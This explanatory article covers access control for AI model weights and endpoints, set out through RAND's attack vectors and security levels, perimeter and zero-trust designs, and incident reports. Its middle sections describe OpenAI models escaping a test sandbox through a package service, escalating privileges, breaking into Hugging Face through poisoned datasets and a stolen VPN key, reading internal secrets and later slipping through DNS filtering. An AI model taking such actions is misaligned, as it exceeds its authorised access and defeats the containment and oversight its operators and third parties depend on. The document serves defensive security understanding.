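# Access control for AI model weights and deployment endpoints

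## Weights, endpoints and the attackers they face

Access control for AI models is the set of measures a company uses to control who may copy a model and who may use it. These measures protect the model's weights and its endpoints. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without going through its owner. An endpoint is the network address where a running model accepts requests. Chatbot users and programs that call a model over the internet both use an endpoint, and neither receives the weights.

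Meta and Nvidia favor publishing model weights, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep their frontier models (the most capable ones) closed, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a paper on graded access to AI. Guarding a copy of the weights is pointless once they are public, so access controls matter for closed models and those not yet released.

### What an intruder gains from each

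Model weights are attractive to steal because training a model costs a great deal and running it costs very little. The research organization RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Generating about 750 words with such a model cost less than half a cent. Rebuilding a model from scratch requires chips, data and know-how, while a thief with the weights needs only enough computing power to run them and the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together. An expert may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

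The owner cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights. The thief can duplicate it and run it on hardware outside the owner's control, where the filters, usage logs and account bans on the company's own endpoint don't apply. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests is still in the weights, but it can be removed cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites experiments in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues got a similar result with only about a hundred training examples. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is small beside current frontier models, so the cost today is probably higher, though still tiny compared with the cost of training. A thief could then redistribute the unrestricted version at scale. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda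 for the field, gives this danger as one reason to protect weights in hardware.

Access to an endpoint is worth less to an attacker than the weights, and the owner can revoke it. A company that notices the misuse can cancel the key, close the account or shut the endpoint down, and the intruder keeps only the answers already obtained. Until then the intruder has full use of the model, often at someone else's expense. Some criminals steal access to language models and resell it, a practice known as LLMjacking. *警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese news report (林, 2026), relates that Google's threat intelligence group and its security firm Mandiant put the fraudulent charges at up to $100,000 in a single day and up to $1 million in total for some victims. Other harms are harder to measure. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, a week of unauthorized use may do harm that cancelling the key cannot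 undo.

Weights and endpoints are not fully separate assets. Some endpoints let customers fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on their own examples, and Zhan and colleagues used such a service to remove the protections of a closed model whose weights they never held. An outsider can also train an imitation of a model on its answers to many questions, a technique called distillation. Endpoints also run on machines that have the weights loaded. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip memory, points out that companies train on fairly uniform, purpose-built clusters but serve users from rented chips and shared data centers in many places, where the same weights remain unchanged through millions of requests. Serving a model from more places therefore gives attackers more places where they might copy it.

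### One request, step by step

Suppose a law firm's software asks a model to summarize a contract.

1. The software sends the contract to the endpoint together with an API key, a long string of characters that the AI company issued to the firm. The key is a credential: something that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission.
2. The endpoint looks up the key and finds that it belongs to the law firm. This is authentication, establishing who or what is making a request.
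3. The endpoint checks whether the firm's account may use this model, and how much. This is authorization, deciding whether that person or program may do what it asks.
4. A server that already holds the weights in memory computes the summary and returns it as text. The weights stay where they are.

Most API keys are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds them. If a thief copies the firm's key, steps 2 and 3 go as before, and the endpoint identifies the thief as the law firm. The damage then depends on least privilege, the practice of giving each person or program only the access its task needs. The firm's key should give access to one model, but not to the firm's billing records or training data. The company's own machines should be limited in the same way, so the server in step 4 should be able to read only the weights it runs.

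For every access control, from a key to a locked building, we can ask what an attacker must obtain to pass it and what the attacker can then reach. With the law firm's key, an attacker must copy a string of text and can then use one model until someone cancels the key.

### Thirty-eight ways in

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, provides a common vocabulary for describing attacks. Drawing on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, it lists 38 attack vectors, which are distinct methods that bring an attacker closer to copying the weights. A method was included if there was evidence that it had worked in the real world, if several experts described cases that never became public, or if most of the experts who commented on it considered it new but likely.

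| Category | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Known flaws in outdated software; zero-days (flaws unknown to the vendor) |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking employees; using exposed keys and passwords |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Flaws or deliberate backdoors in the login or encryption software |
| Bypassing the security system | 3 | Configuration errors; extra, less secure copies of the weights |
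| AI-specific vectors | 5 | Distillation; flaws in machine-learning software |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps; reading signals that leak from hardware |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Planted devices; armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Suppliers' equipment or code; vendors with access to information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery; extortion; placing a spy as a job candidate |

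The experts then scored how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each method, from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance) to 5 (more than 80 percent). For access control, attackers scored much higher when they targeted people and credentials than when they targeted the system itself. Even amateurs got a 3 for using exposed credentials and for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access away. For exploiting flaws in the system's encryption or authentication, amateurs got a 1, criminal syndicates a 2, and the best-funded state operations only a 3.

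These scores are rough judgments about an average technology company with basic defenses, and "success" means one useful step toward the weights, not the whole theft. Some are also dated. Nevo and colleagues gave amateurs a score of 1 for finding zero-days, but the security researcher Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, that by May 2025 someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find one in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Skills that RAND reserved for professionals have since become easier to obtain, so the low scores in the amateur column deserve the least trust.

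The list covers theft, copying and mimicry of weights, but RAND left the misuse of legitimate endpoints out of scope. A company could follow the report exactly and still lose control of who uses its model.

### Five attackers, five levels

RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation. For each class, it defines a security level (SL) as the protection that should stop those attackers.

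| Class | Size of the operation | Who this includes | Level meant to withstand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working opportunistically | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
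| OC4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state infrastructure built over decades | The top priorities of the most capable states | SL5 |

The levels are cumulative, and each has a benchmark listing the measures that RAND estimates to be the minimum. SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as least privilege and a second proof of identity at login. At SL2, the weights are stored only on servers, not laptops. SL3 is the first level with serious protections against insiders. Even authorized staff can access the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. From SL4 on, hardware must enforce the critical limits, because the attacker may know of software flaws that the defender doesn't. SL3 calls for two independent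 layers of defense, SL4 for four, and SL5 for eight.

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. Systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" their attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024, and thought that standard industry methods could not defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. This is a problem for companies that serve models to the public, because their endpoints have to be connected to the internet. The SL5 benchmark exempts weights in production use from complete network isolation, but RAND also calls for new hardware before a model could serve users at that level.

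The experts agreed about the low end of the scale but not the high end. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said weights are not secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND presents the levels as a calibration tool and explicitly not as a standard that a company can pass.

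### How others have used the levels

They have nonetheless become a yardstick. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of around 40 people from across the industry that set out to give US AI companies the option of SL5 within three years. In the same May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and working toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. The estimate was informal, as companies do not publish their levels. Thiergart also said weights still sometimes sat on researchers' laptops, which falls short of SL2 by RAND's benchmark.

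In July 2026, RAND extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) keeps the nine categories and five attacker classes, and lists 44 vectors, drawing on consultations with 20 experts. It takes most of the vectors from the earlier report and adds six, including the risk from former employees, drawing secrets out of staff in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

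Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare the theft of weights with the theft of insights. Stolen weights can be used at once, without further research. A stolen insight is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but it can then improve successive generations of models. Weights can take up terabytes, and a company can keep them in a few places and monitor the data that leaves, whereas an insight may be short enough to explain in a phone call. For insights, they therefore make compartmentalization, telling each employee only what the work requires, the main defense, and their experts worried most about human intelligence. Controls on files and endpoints can do little to stop an employee from carelessly revealing an insight in conversation. They do protect insights indirectly, since weights reveal some of the techniques used to make them, so the proposed security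 levels for insights build on those for weights. A company may still aim for a higher level for one than for the other, for instance SL4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

### The public record on theft

News reports about "leaked" models confuse three kinds of events. In a theft, someone with no right to the weights copies them. In a leak, someone who received the weights legitimately passes them on. In unauthorized use of an endpoint, an outsider sends requests to the model without obtaining its weights. Outsiders' use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was unauthorized endpoint use. The spread of Meta's LLaMA in 2023, after Meta had shared it with researchers, was a leak. RAND counts LLaMA and, arguably, a model from the French company Mistral as irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time.

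The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found no confirmed and publicly documented case of model weight theft as of December 2025. However, thefts may have gone unreported or unnoticed. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state operations they knew of had never become public, and copying weights leaves the original in place, which makes a theft harder to notice.

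Events in 2026 qualify the finding but don't overturn it for frontier models. In July, intruders reached internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models (*Security incident disclosure*, Hugging Face, 2026). Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, is the closer case. On October 6 it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. On October 24 intruders came back through a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines (Greig, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, 2026). Fireworks attributed the first attack to a well-known criminal group motivated by money.

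Fireworks AI, which hosts customers' models, added model weights to the losses in its updated notice of November 9. 林 describes the weights as incomplete, and 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, describes them as unfinished and belonging to a small number of customers. They may have been fragments of files or models still in training, but either way outsiders accessed weights that their owners had not released. No developer has publicly confirmed the theft of a complete frontier model. Fireworks found no evidence that customers' prompts or the models' answers had leaked, and its investigation was still open in November.

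## Perimeter designs, which trust what is inside the network

The simplest way to protect a file or a server is to make it hard to reach. In a perimeter design, a company puts its machines on a private network, guards the few points where that network meets the internet, and lets the machines inside connect to each other with little further checking. Two perimeters failed in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, described above. The intruders were OpenAI's own models, which got out of a closed test environment and then into Hugging Face's internal network.

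### How a perimeter decides

A firewall stands between two networks and compares each new connection with a list of rules. A rule typically gives the connection's origin, its destination and the type of service, and the first rule that matches applies. A simplified list for an AI company might look like this:

| Rule | From | To | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internet | Public endpoint | Allow |
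| 2 | Public endpoint | Model servers | Allow |
| 3 | Staff VPN | Research machines and their storage | Allow |
| 4 | Research machines | Package service | Allow |
| 5 | Package service | Public software sites | Allow |
| 6 | Anywhere | Anywhere | Refuse |

Because of the last rule, the firewall refuses any connection that nobody anticipated. But the rules cover only addresses and services, so a connection from a permitted address gets through whether an employee, a thief or a hijacked program opened it.

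The staff VPN (virtual private network) in rule 3 extends the internal network to people elsewhere. Software on an employee's laptop opens an encrypted connection to a gateway at the edge of the company's network. The gateway checks a password, key or certificate and gives the laptop an internal address. After that, the firewall treats the laptop much like a machine in the building.

Large networks also have internal firewalls that divide them into segments, such as separate ones for model servers, research and payroll. Segmentation limits lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from the first system they entered to others reachable from it. Machines within the same segment can usually connect to each other freely.

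Suppose a researcher at home wants a checkpoint, a copy of a model's weights saved partway through training. The researcher first tries to connect directly to the storage server, and rule 6 blocks the connection because it comes from the internet. The researcher then logs in to the VPN, which gives the laptop an internal address, and rule 3 allows the connection. The VPN login was the only check, so the researcher can now copy the file unless the storage server requires its own login.

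Suppose a test program on a research machine requests the same checkpoint. The program and the storage server are in the same network segment, so the request never crosses a firewall and no rule applies to it. The server sends the file, and would do so even if an intruder had taken over the program.

For weights, the rules on outgoing traffic matter as much as the rules on incoming traffic, because a thief has to get the file out. Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training* summarizes an earlier OpenAI design that kept weights in storage reachable over private links and let traffic leave only for predefined targets. A list of allowed destinations is short and easy to audit, but each machine on it has connections of its own. No single rule in the table lets a research machine reach the internet, but rules 4 and 5 together create a route if someone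 can make the package service forward requests.

The extreme case is an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any other. People carry data in and out on physical media, so an intruder has to get a person or an object inside. According to The Decoder, one of six security measures OpenAI once proposed was that AI systems should be able to run offline, isolated from untrusted networks. Isolation is feasible for storing weights and, with effort, for training, but it rules out serving the public.

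### What perimeters do well

A company may run thousands of internal servers but have only a dozen points where outside traffic can enter, few enough for a small team to patch and watch. The servers behind them will have flaws too, but blocking outside connections at the perimeter can protect all of those servers at once, even against flaws nobody has discovered yet, because an attacker has to connect to a server to exploit its flaws.

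The rules are also simple enough to test. An auditor can try to reach the internet from a research machine and see whether the connection fails. Testing the login code of several hundred programs takes far longer, and the result is out of date when one of them changes.

Controllers for power and cooling, older laboratory equipment and much internal research software were built without a way to check who is connecting. Until the owner replaces them or puts a program in front of them to do the checking, the network perimeter is their only protection.

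Perimeter designs assume that whatever is inside the network is harmless and that traffic crosses the boundary only as the designers intended.

### How the models got out of OpenAI's test environment

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. According to its technical report on the incident, it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it never planned to release. The test, ExploitGym, measures a model's full ability, so OpenAI ran it without the filters that block such work in its products. Containment therefore depended heavily on the perimeter around the test environment.

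Each test ran in its own container, an isolated software environment, with no direct internet access. But models that write and run programs need packages, the ready-made components used to build most software. OpenAI provided them through a package service on its own network, JFrog's Artifactory. The containers could reach this service, which could fetch packages from public sites. This is the arrangement in rules 4 and 5.

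OpenAI had also given many research workloads the same credential for fetching packages from the package service. A shared credential shows that a request comes from a permitted program, but not which one. On June 26, models found a flaw in how the service issued credentials and used the shared credential to obtain administrator rights.

The models were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved in OpenAI's evaluations. The models rarely gave up, and they inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* points out that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

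On July 9, one copy of the research model, which had gained full control of the virtual machine around its container, tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the attempt even though the model controlled the machine. It then got out through flaws in the package service, which was an exception to the network restrictions.

### Four warnings

Models had escaped before July 9, using the package service to reach the internet as early as May 26. OpenAI had several chances to notice before Hugging Face was affected.

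| Date | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 (approximately) | An internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access | Models went on misusing the package service |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
| July 5 | The package service had gone down, and responders found that someone had administrator control of it | OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it; cyber evaluations resumed on July 7 |
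| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related activity by the package service's accounts | Responders began stopping ExploitGym about five and a half hours later |

By July 5, responders knew how serious the problem was, and that day they removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the requests that models could make. These were sensible repairs to known faults, but the rebuilt service was still connected to both the internet and the test containers. Models reached an outside website through it again at 00:06 UTC on July 8. The rebuilt service also issued access tokens, valid for a year, to requesters that had not identified themselves, so removing the shared credential improved security less than it appeared to.

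OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It believes that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Detection was part of the failure, but cutting the route on May 26 or July 5 would have stopped this escape without better detection.

### How the models got into Hugging Face

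Hugging Face had to keep outsiders out of its internal network while processing files they uploaded. Anyone with an account can publish a dataset on the platform. The programs that open these datasets to generate previews, called workers, ran inside the network perimeter.

On July 10, a model found 14 Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset, all of which gave permission to write to the platform. Over the next day, models published datasets that caused workers to disclose credentials and then to run the models' commands. By OpenAI's count, the models eventually ran code on 41 production workers.

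The intrusion then spread through lateral movement. A worker's machine held credentials for its cluster, a group of machines under common management, and those credentials led to others. In under 13 hours, the models went from running code in one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters. Hugging Face noted that this happened over a weekend, and one of its remedies was an alert system that reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

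Permissions inside the network affected how much access each credential gave. One copy of GPT-5.6 obtained a worker machine's temporary credentials and could read information about that machine, but the cluster denied its requests for a wider listing and for stored secrets. Other models held credentials with broader permissions and could read production secrets.

The credentials that the models collected included a key to Hugging Face's VPN. Late on July 12, they used it to connect an outside machine to the company's private network. The machine belonged to a customer of the cloud provider Modal, who had put an application online without authentication. Within two hours, models were downloading source code from repositories that Hugging Face protected by network location, and they took four private repositories in all. Hugging Face had assumed that any machine on the VPN was a company machine,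 but a stolen key was enough to connect an outside one.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16, without knowing whose models were responsible. It reconstructed events from a log of more than 17,000 actions. Safety filters on commercial AI models blocked analysis of the log because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its network again. It then closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and tightened the rules on what its clusters may run.

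### July 19 and OpenAI's own secrets

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI found the connection only after models had broken further into its own systems.

On July 19, a different unreleased model found key material that the earlier intruders had left in the package service's storage, in an area that anyone inside the network could read without logging in. The model could use it to issue itself new administrator credentials. Models then gained control of the machine running the service and of its cluster. They also stole credentials for OpenAI's secrets store, a central system that holds passwords and keys for other systems. They read 956 secrets from it, including the package service's master keys and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

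The first alert came at 12:03 UTC. The secrets were read at 14:43, according to the logs, and responders began shutting down the evaluation at 17:37. In the same run, models also changed the perimeter from inside by creating new public entrances to OpenAI's cloud network, which may have exposed a small part of its internal research infrastructure to the internet.

On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the models' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day. It said the incident did not affect customer data or its products, and it did not report any copying of model weights. The incident is therefore only indirect evidence about the security of weights, but it shows how far an intruder can get through the kind of network in which companies develop and test models.

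### What OpenAI changed

On July 20, OpenAI first denied all outbound network access to research workloads. It then cut the research environment off from the package service and removed the service from that environment. This closed the route that the July 5 repairs had left open.

OpenAI also secured the weights of the models involved. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using that model family and locked down the weights. Six days later they found one more checkpoint in use and shut it down too. RAND lists extra copies of weights as an attack vector, and the missed checkpoint shows how easily a company can lose track of one, even while looking for it. OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began rekeying them, which means encrypting them under new keys. An intruder who has read hundreds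 of secrets may also have the old keys.

The longer-term plan in OpenAI's technical report has two layers of network isolation for high-risk workloads, one around the sandbox and an independent one around the whole cluster. Traffic may leave only for approved destinations, and the approval must account for indirect routes through shared services. Workloads can no longer change their own network boundaries. There are also detectors for intrusions and unusual volumes of outgoing data.

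OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that, under the new design, compromising one workload or supporting service must not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. The package service did not meet this requirement in July. The same August statement describes changes inside the perimeter, such as fewer standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds permanently whether or not it needs them. OpenAI said the whole effort came at "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many workloads for its upcoming Astra model were still on hold at the time.

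On September 20, the boundary failed again. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that a research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Nearly every program needs DNS and packages, so administrators tend to leave a path open for both. According to the article's headline, the kill switch also failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

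Since then, the company has moved closer to an air gap. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that models in training now use a stored copy of the web. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes using the company's strongest models to attack the new boundaries. The models found escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. It is better for OpenAI to learn of these weaknesses from its own tests, but they suggest that a model trying to escape can still get through a newly rebuilt perimeter.

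OpenAI's latest statement, *Managing frontier AI risk* of November 18, keeps sandboxes as the main containment during research and calls the overall approach defense in depth. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarizes the other safeguards. If a research model reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. Teams of models keep testing the barriers, which OpenAI does not claim are unbreachable. A central shutdown system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the shutdown system itself goes down.

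The courts are now considering how often the older perimeter failed. California has sued OpenAI, alleging at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents escaped testing environments.

### Are perimeters obsolete?

Supporters of zero-trust designs, which check each request wherever it comes from, often call the perimeter obsolete, and the incident is good evidence for their view. A rented machine could access Hugging Face's repositories because it had joined the right network. Parts of OpenAI's package service answered requests from inside the network without checking who sent them. If the repositories had checked the person and device behind each request, the VPN key alone would not have been enough to gain access.

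OpenAI's repairs count against the claim. After a perimeter failed badly, OpenAI responded with a stricter one and added checks inside it. This made sense because the workloads that escaped were OpenAI's own, started by its own staff. An identity check would have correctly confirmed that each was a genuine OpenAI evaluation. The danger was in where they could connect, which a perimeter limits. Identity checks can also have flaws, like any software. In June, the models gained administrator rights through a flaw in the part of the package service that issued credentials.

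The evidence supports using a perimeter to refuse everyone outside the network, but being inside it should not be enough to get access.

Even this reduced role is harder to fill than it was a few years ago. Having few entry points helps only if attackers rarely find new flaws in them, and between June 26 and July 13 the models found at least three previously unknown flaws in a single product. OpenAI's answer is to use several independent layers, so that an attacker needs more than one flaw. These layers must be independent in practice. In July, a single secrets store held both the master keys of the package service and credentials for the tool that was supposed to detect misuse of that service. An intruder who reads such a store can attack both prevention and detection.

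The strictest perimeter also protects a model for only part of the time it is in use. EconoTimes reports that once a model passes OpenAI's tests for internal use, employees can run it with access to the internet and company systems. A firewall at a public endpoint can do little to distinguish a customer from a thief who has the customer's key.

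## Zero-trust designs, which check every request

A zero-trust design treats a company's network as if an intruder were already on it. A connection from the office gets no more trust than one from a hotel, and permission to open one file does not grant access to another. Software decides on each request separately, based on who or what is asking, from which device and for which resource.

### Where the idea came from

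Before the term "zero trust" existed, the US defense department worked on a strategy called "black core", which moved protection from the edge of the network to individual transactions. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea from black core to the Jericho Forum, a group of security specialists who in 2004 drew attention to the weakness of single, static defenses around large networks.

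The Jericho Forum set out its principles as eleven "commandments". Under the May 2007 version, boundary firewalls still provide basic protection, but individual systems and data must be able to protect themselves, and every device must be able to follow its security rules on an untrusted network. The forum called the decline of the perimeter inevitable and told companies to plan for it. According to Microsoft, the forum closed in 2013, after The Open Group, a standards body, absorbed it. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, coined the term "zero trust" for the broader concept that grew out of this work.

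Google began moving its own staff off its corporate VPN in 2010, as Saltonstall (2017) recalls in *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN*, and named the zero-trust replacement BeyondCorp. Ward (2014) explains in *BeyondCorp*, the first of several papers on the project, that an attacker who breaches a perimeter has relatively easy access to everything on the internal network, and that mobile devices and cloud services make the perimeter harder to enforce. Google therefore moved its internal applications onto the internet and put access checks in front of each one.

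In a later paper with the same main title, Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues described how those checks work. BeyondCorp treats internal and external networks as equally untrusted and sorts access into tiers based on the device, its condition and its user. Under such a scheme, a phone that has missed its latest security update might still have access to the staff calendar but not the source code.

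### The seven tenets

The standard statement of zero trust is the 2020 document by Rose and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued as Special Publication 800-207. It defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions about each request on a network that the defender assumes an attacker has already compromised. In plain words, its seven tenets are:

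1. Every data source and computing service is a resource to protect, whether it is a file of weights or a printer.
2. The company secures all communication, and a request from its own building must meet the same requirements as a request from anywhere else.
3. Permission covers one resource for one session, with the least privilege the task needs.
4. The decision depends on current facts about the user, the program, the device and the circumstances.
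5. The company monitors the condition of its devices and may refuse one with known flaws.
6. Authentication and authorization come before access, and may come again during a session.
7. The company collects data on its devices, traffic and requests, and uses the data to improve its rules.

The third tenet is looser than the slogan "check every request". Rose and colleagues allow for a requester to have been evaluated only "sometime recently", so a system that checks once and then leaves a connection open all day could still pass as zero trust. They present the tenets as an ideal that few organizations will meet in full. Under their approach, network location can still count against a request, as when a company refuses connections from abroad, but a good location is never enough on its own to grant access.

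Rose and colleagues compare the trusted part of a network, which they call an implicit trust zone, to an airport boarding area. Passengers who have passed the security checkpoint can walk around the area without further checks. A perimeter design has one checkpoint and a large boarding area, while a zero-trust design puts a checkpoint as close as possible to each gate. Some zone always remains, even if it contains only one server, so companies can move toward zero trust gradually.

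### One decision, step by step

Rose and colleagues divide the work among three parts, which a product may combine:

- The policy engine decides whether to grant, deny or revoke access.
- The policy administrator carries out the decision by setting up or shutting down the connection.
- The policy enforcement point stands in front of the resource and lets through only the connections that the administrator has set up.

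Suppose an engineer at an AI company needs a checkpoint from a training run. In one common arrangement, a program on the engineer's laptop and a gateway in front of the storage server together form the enforcement point. The request then goes as follows.

1. **Request.** The program on the laptop sends the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine.
2. **User identity.** The engineer has logged in with a password and a second factor, such as a physical security key. The engine looks up the account and finds that its owner works on this training run.
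3. **Device state.** The laptop presents a certificate showing that it belongs to the company. The engine compares the laptop's software with the company's records and looks for missing updates or unapproved programs.
4. **Resource.** The engine reads the requirements for this checkpoint, which might be membership of the project, a company device and a second factor.
5. **Context.** The engine considers the time, the location, the engineer's usual behavior and any warnings of attacks in progress.
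6. **Decision.** Some engines require every condition to hold. Others weigh the evidence and demand a minimum level of confidence, which can be higher for weights than for a calendar.
7. **Short session.** If the answer is yes, the administrator issues a credential for this session and configures the gateway to accept it. The connection closes when the work is done, when time runs out or when a security alert arrives.
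8. **Log.** The engine records the decision, whether it approved or refused the request.

The engineer can now reach one checkpoint, and a request for the neighboring one starts again at step 1. The company decides separately what the engineer may do with the checkpoint. A company following RAND's SL3 would let the engineer open it only in approved software and would not send the file to the laptop.

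Rose and colleagues also describe using a web portal as the gateway, instead of placing a gateway in front of every server. The portal requires no software on the user's device, so it suits partners and personal laptops, but the company learns less about each device and cannot monitor it between visits.

### Identities for programs

Most requests inside an AI company come from programs, which cannot carry a security key. The usual solution is to put a password or token in the program's settings. It may stay there for years, and other programs may share it, as many of OpenAI's research workloads did.

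The alternative is to have the machines themselves vouch for the programs they run. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, name SPIFFE as one candidate. It is a framework for giving running programs cryptographic identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. In simplified form, such a system works like this:

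1. Administrators register each program by the properties it should have, such as the code it runs and the account and machine it runs on.
2. When a program starts, an identity service on the same machine observes these properties from outside and compares them with the register.
3. If they match, the program receives a certificate with its name and a matching private key. The certificate might be valid for an hour.
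4. When the program connects to a storage server, each side presents its certificate and proves that it holds the private key. This is mutual TLS, a two-way version of the protocol that secures websites. The server then checks whether a program of that name may read the file.
5. Before the hour ends, the identity service repeats the check and issues a new certificate.

A certificate's short life limits what a thief gains. A one-hour certificate stolen with its key at a random moment will work for another half hour on average. A one-year token, which OpenAI's package service was issuing in July, would work for another six months on average unless someone noticed the theft and cancelled it. Short lifetimes help less when an intruder controls the program, because the identity service will keep renewing the certificate as long as the program matches its registration.

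### Two requests in both designs

In a perimeter design, the engineer would also get the file, needing only a single VPN login, and would probably find this more convenient. However, that login would also give access to more of the other files than it would in a zero-trust design.

Now suppose a contractor's account requests a restricted model, which the company offers to only a few approved users. Claude Mythos Preview was such a model when outsiders gained access to it in April 2026. The contractor tests a billing application and doesn't need the model.

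In the perimeter design, the contractor also connects through the VPN. If the model's internal endpoint accepts requests from any internal address, the contractor can use the model, and so can anyone who has stolen the contractor's login. An administrator could put contractors in a separate network segment and block that segment from reaching the model, but would have to change the rule whenever a contractor took on new work or the model moved to another server.

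In the zero-trust design, the outcome depends on who is using the account. A thief with only the password fails both the second-factor check and the device check. The real contractor passes both but is not on the model's list, so the engine refuses the request and logs the attempt. A thief who controls the laptop of a contractor on the list will probably get in, and only the context check or the end of the session can stop them.

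Contractors usually work for another company, which makes their identities harder to check. Rose and colleagues describe two solutions. The AI company can create special accounts for the contractors, but these quickly become hard to manage. Alternatively, the two companies can join a shared identity system in which each accepts the other's logins. A shared system is faster to set up, but the AI company then depends on the other company to close accounts when people leave.

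| | Perimeter design | Zero-trust design |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on the engineer's request | VPN login; firewall rule for staff | Login with second factor; laptop's condition; project membership; context |
| Checks on the contractor's request | VPN login; firewall rule for contractors, if there is one | Login with second factor; laptop's condition; the model's list of approved users; context |
| What a stolen password opens | If the VPN asks for nothing more, every server that the firewall rules allow and that has no login of its own | Nothing by itself, if the policy also requires a second factor and a known device |
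| What a hijacked laptop with an active login opens | The same servers | The resources that this account may use, until an alert or a new login demand interrupts |
| What the log holds | VPN logins; connections between network addresses | Each decision, with the account, device, resource and result |

Both columns describe competent but basic versions. A VPN can require a second factor, and a zero-trust system with careless policies can give every employee access to every checkpoint. The last row matters after a breach, when investigators with a perimeter's logs may know that an internal address connected to a storage server at 2 a.m. but still have to work out who had that address and which files they opened.

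### Evidence of results

Google's experience shows that a very large company can work this way. Google says that most of its employees use BeyondCorp every day. Saltonstall (2017) reported in *How BeyondCorp can help businesses be more productive* that new employees found it easier to get started without a VPN, replacement laptops were quick to activate, and staff could fix many access problems themselves. These are Google's statements about its own project, and it sells a product based on that project. They cover convenience and adoption, and don't include breach counts from before and after the change.

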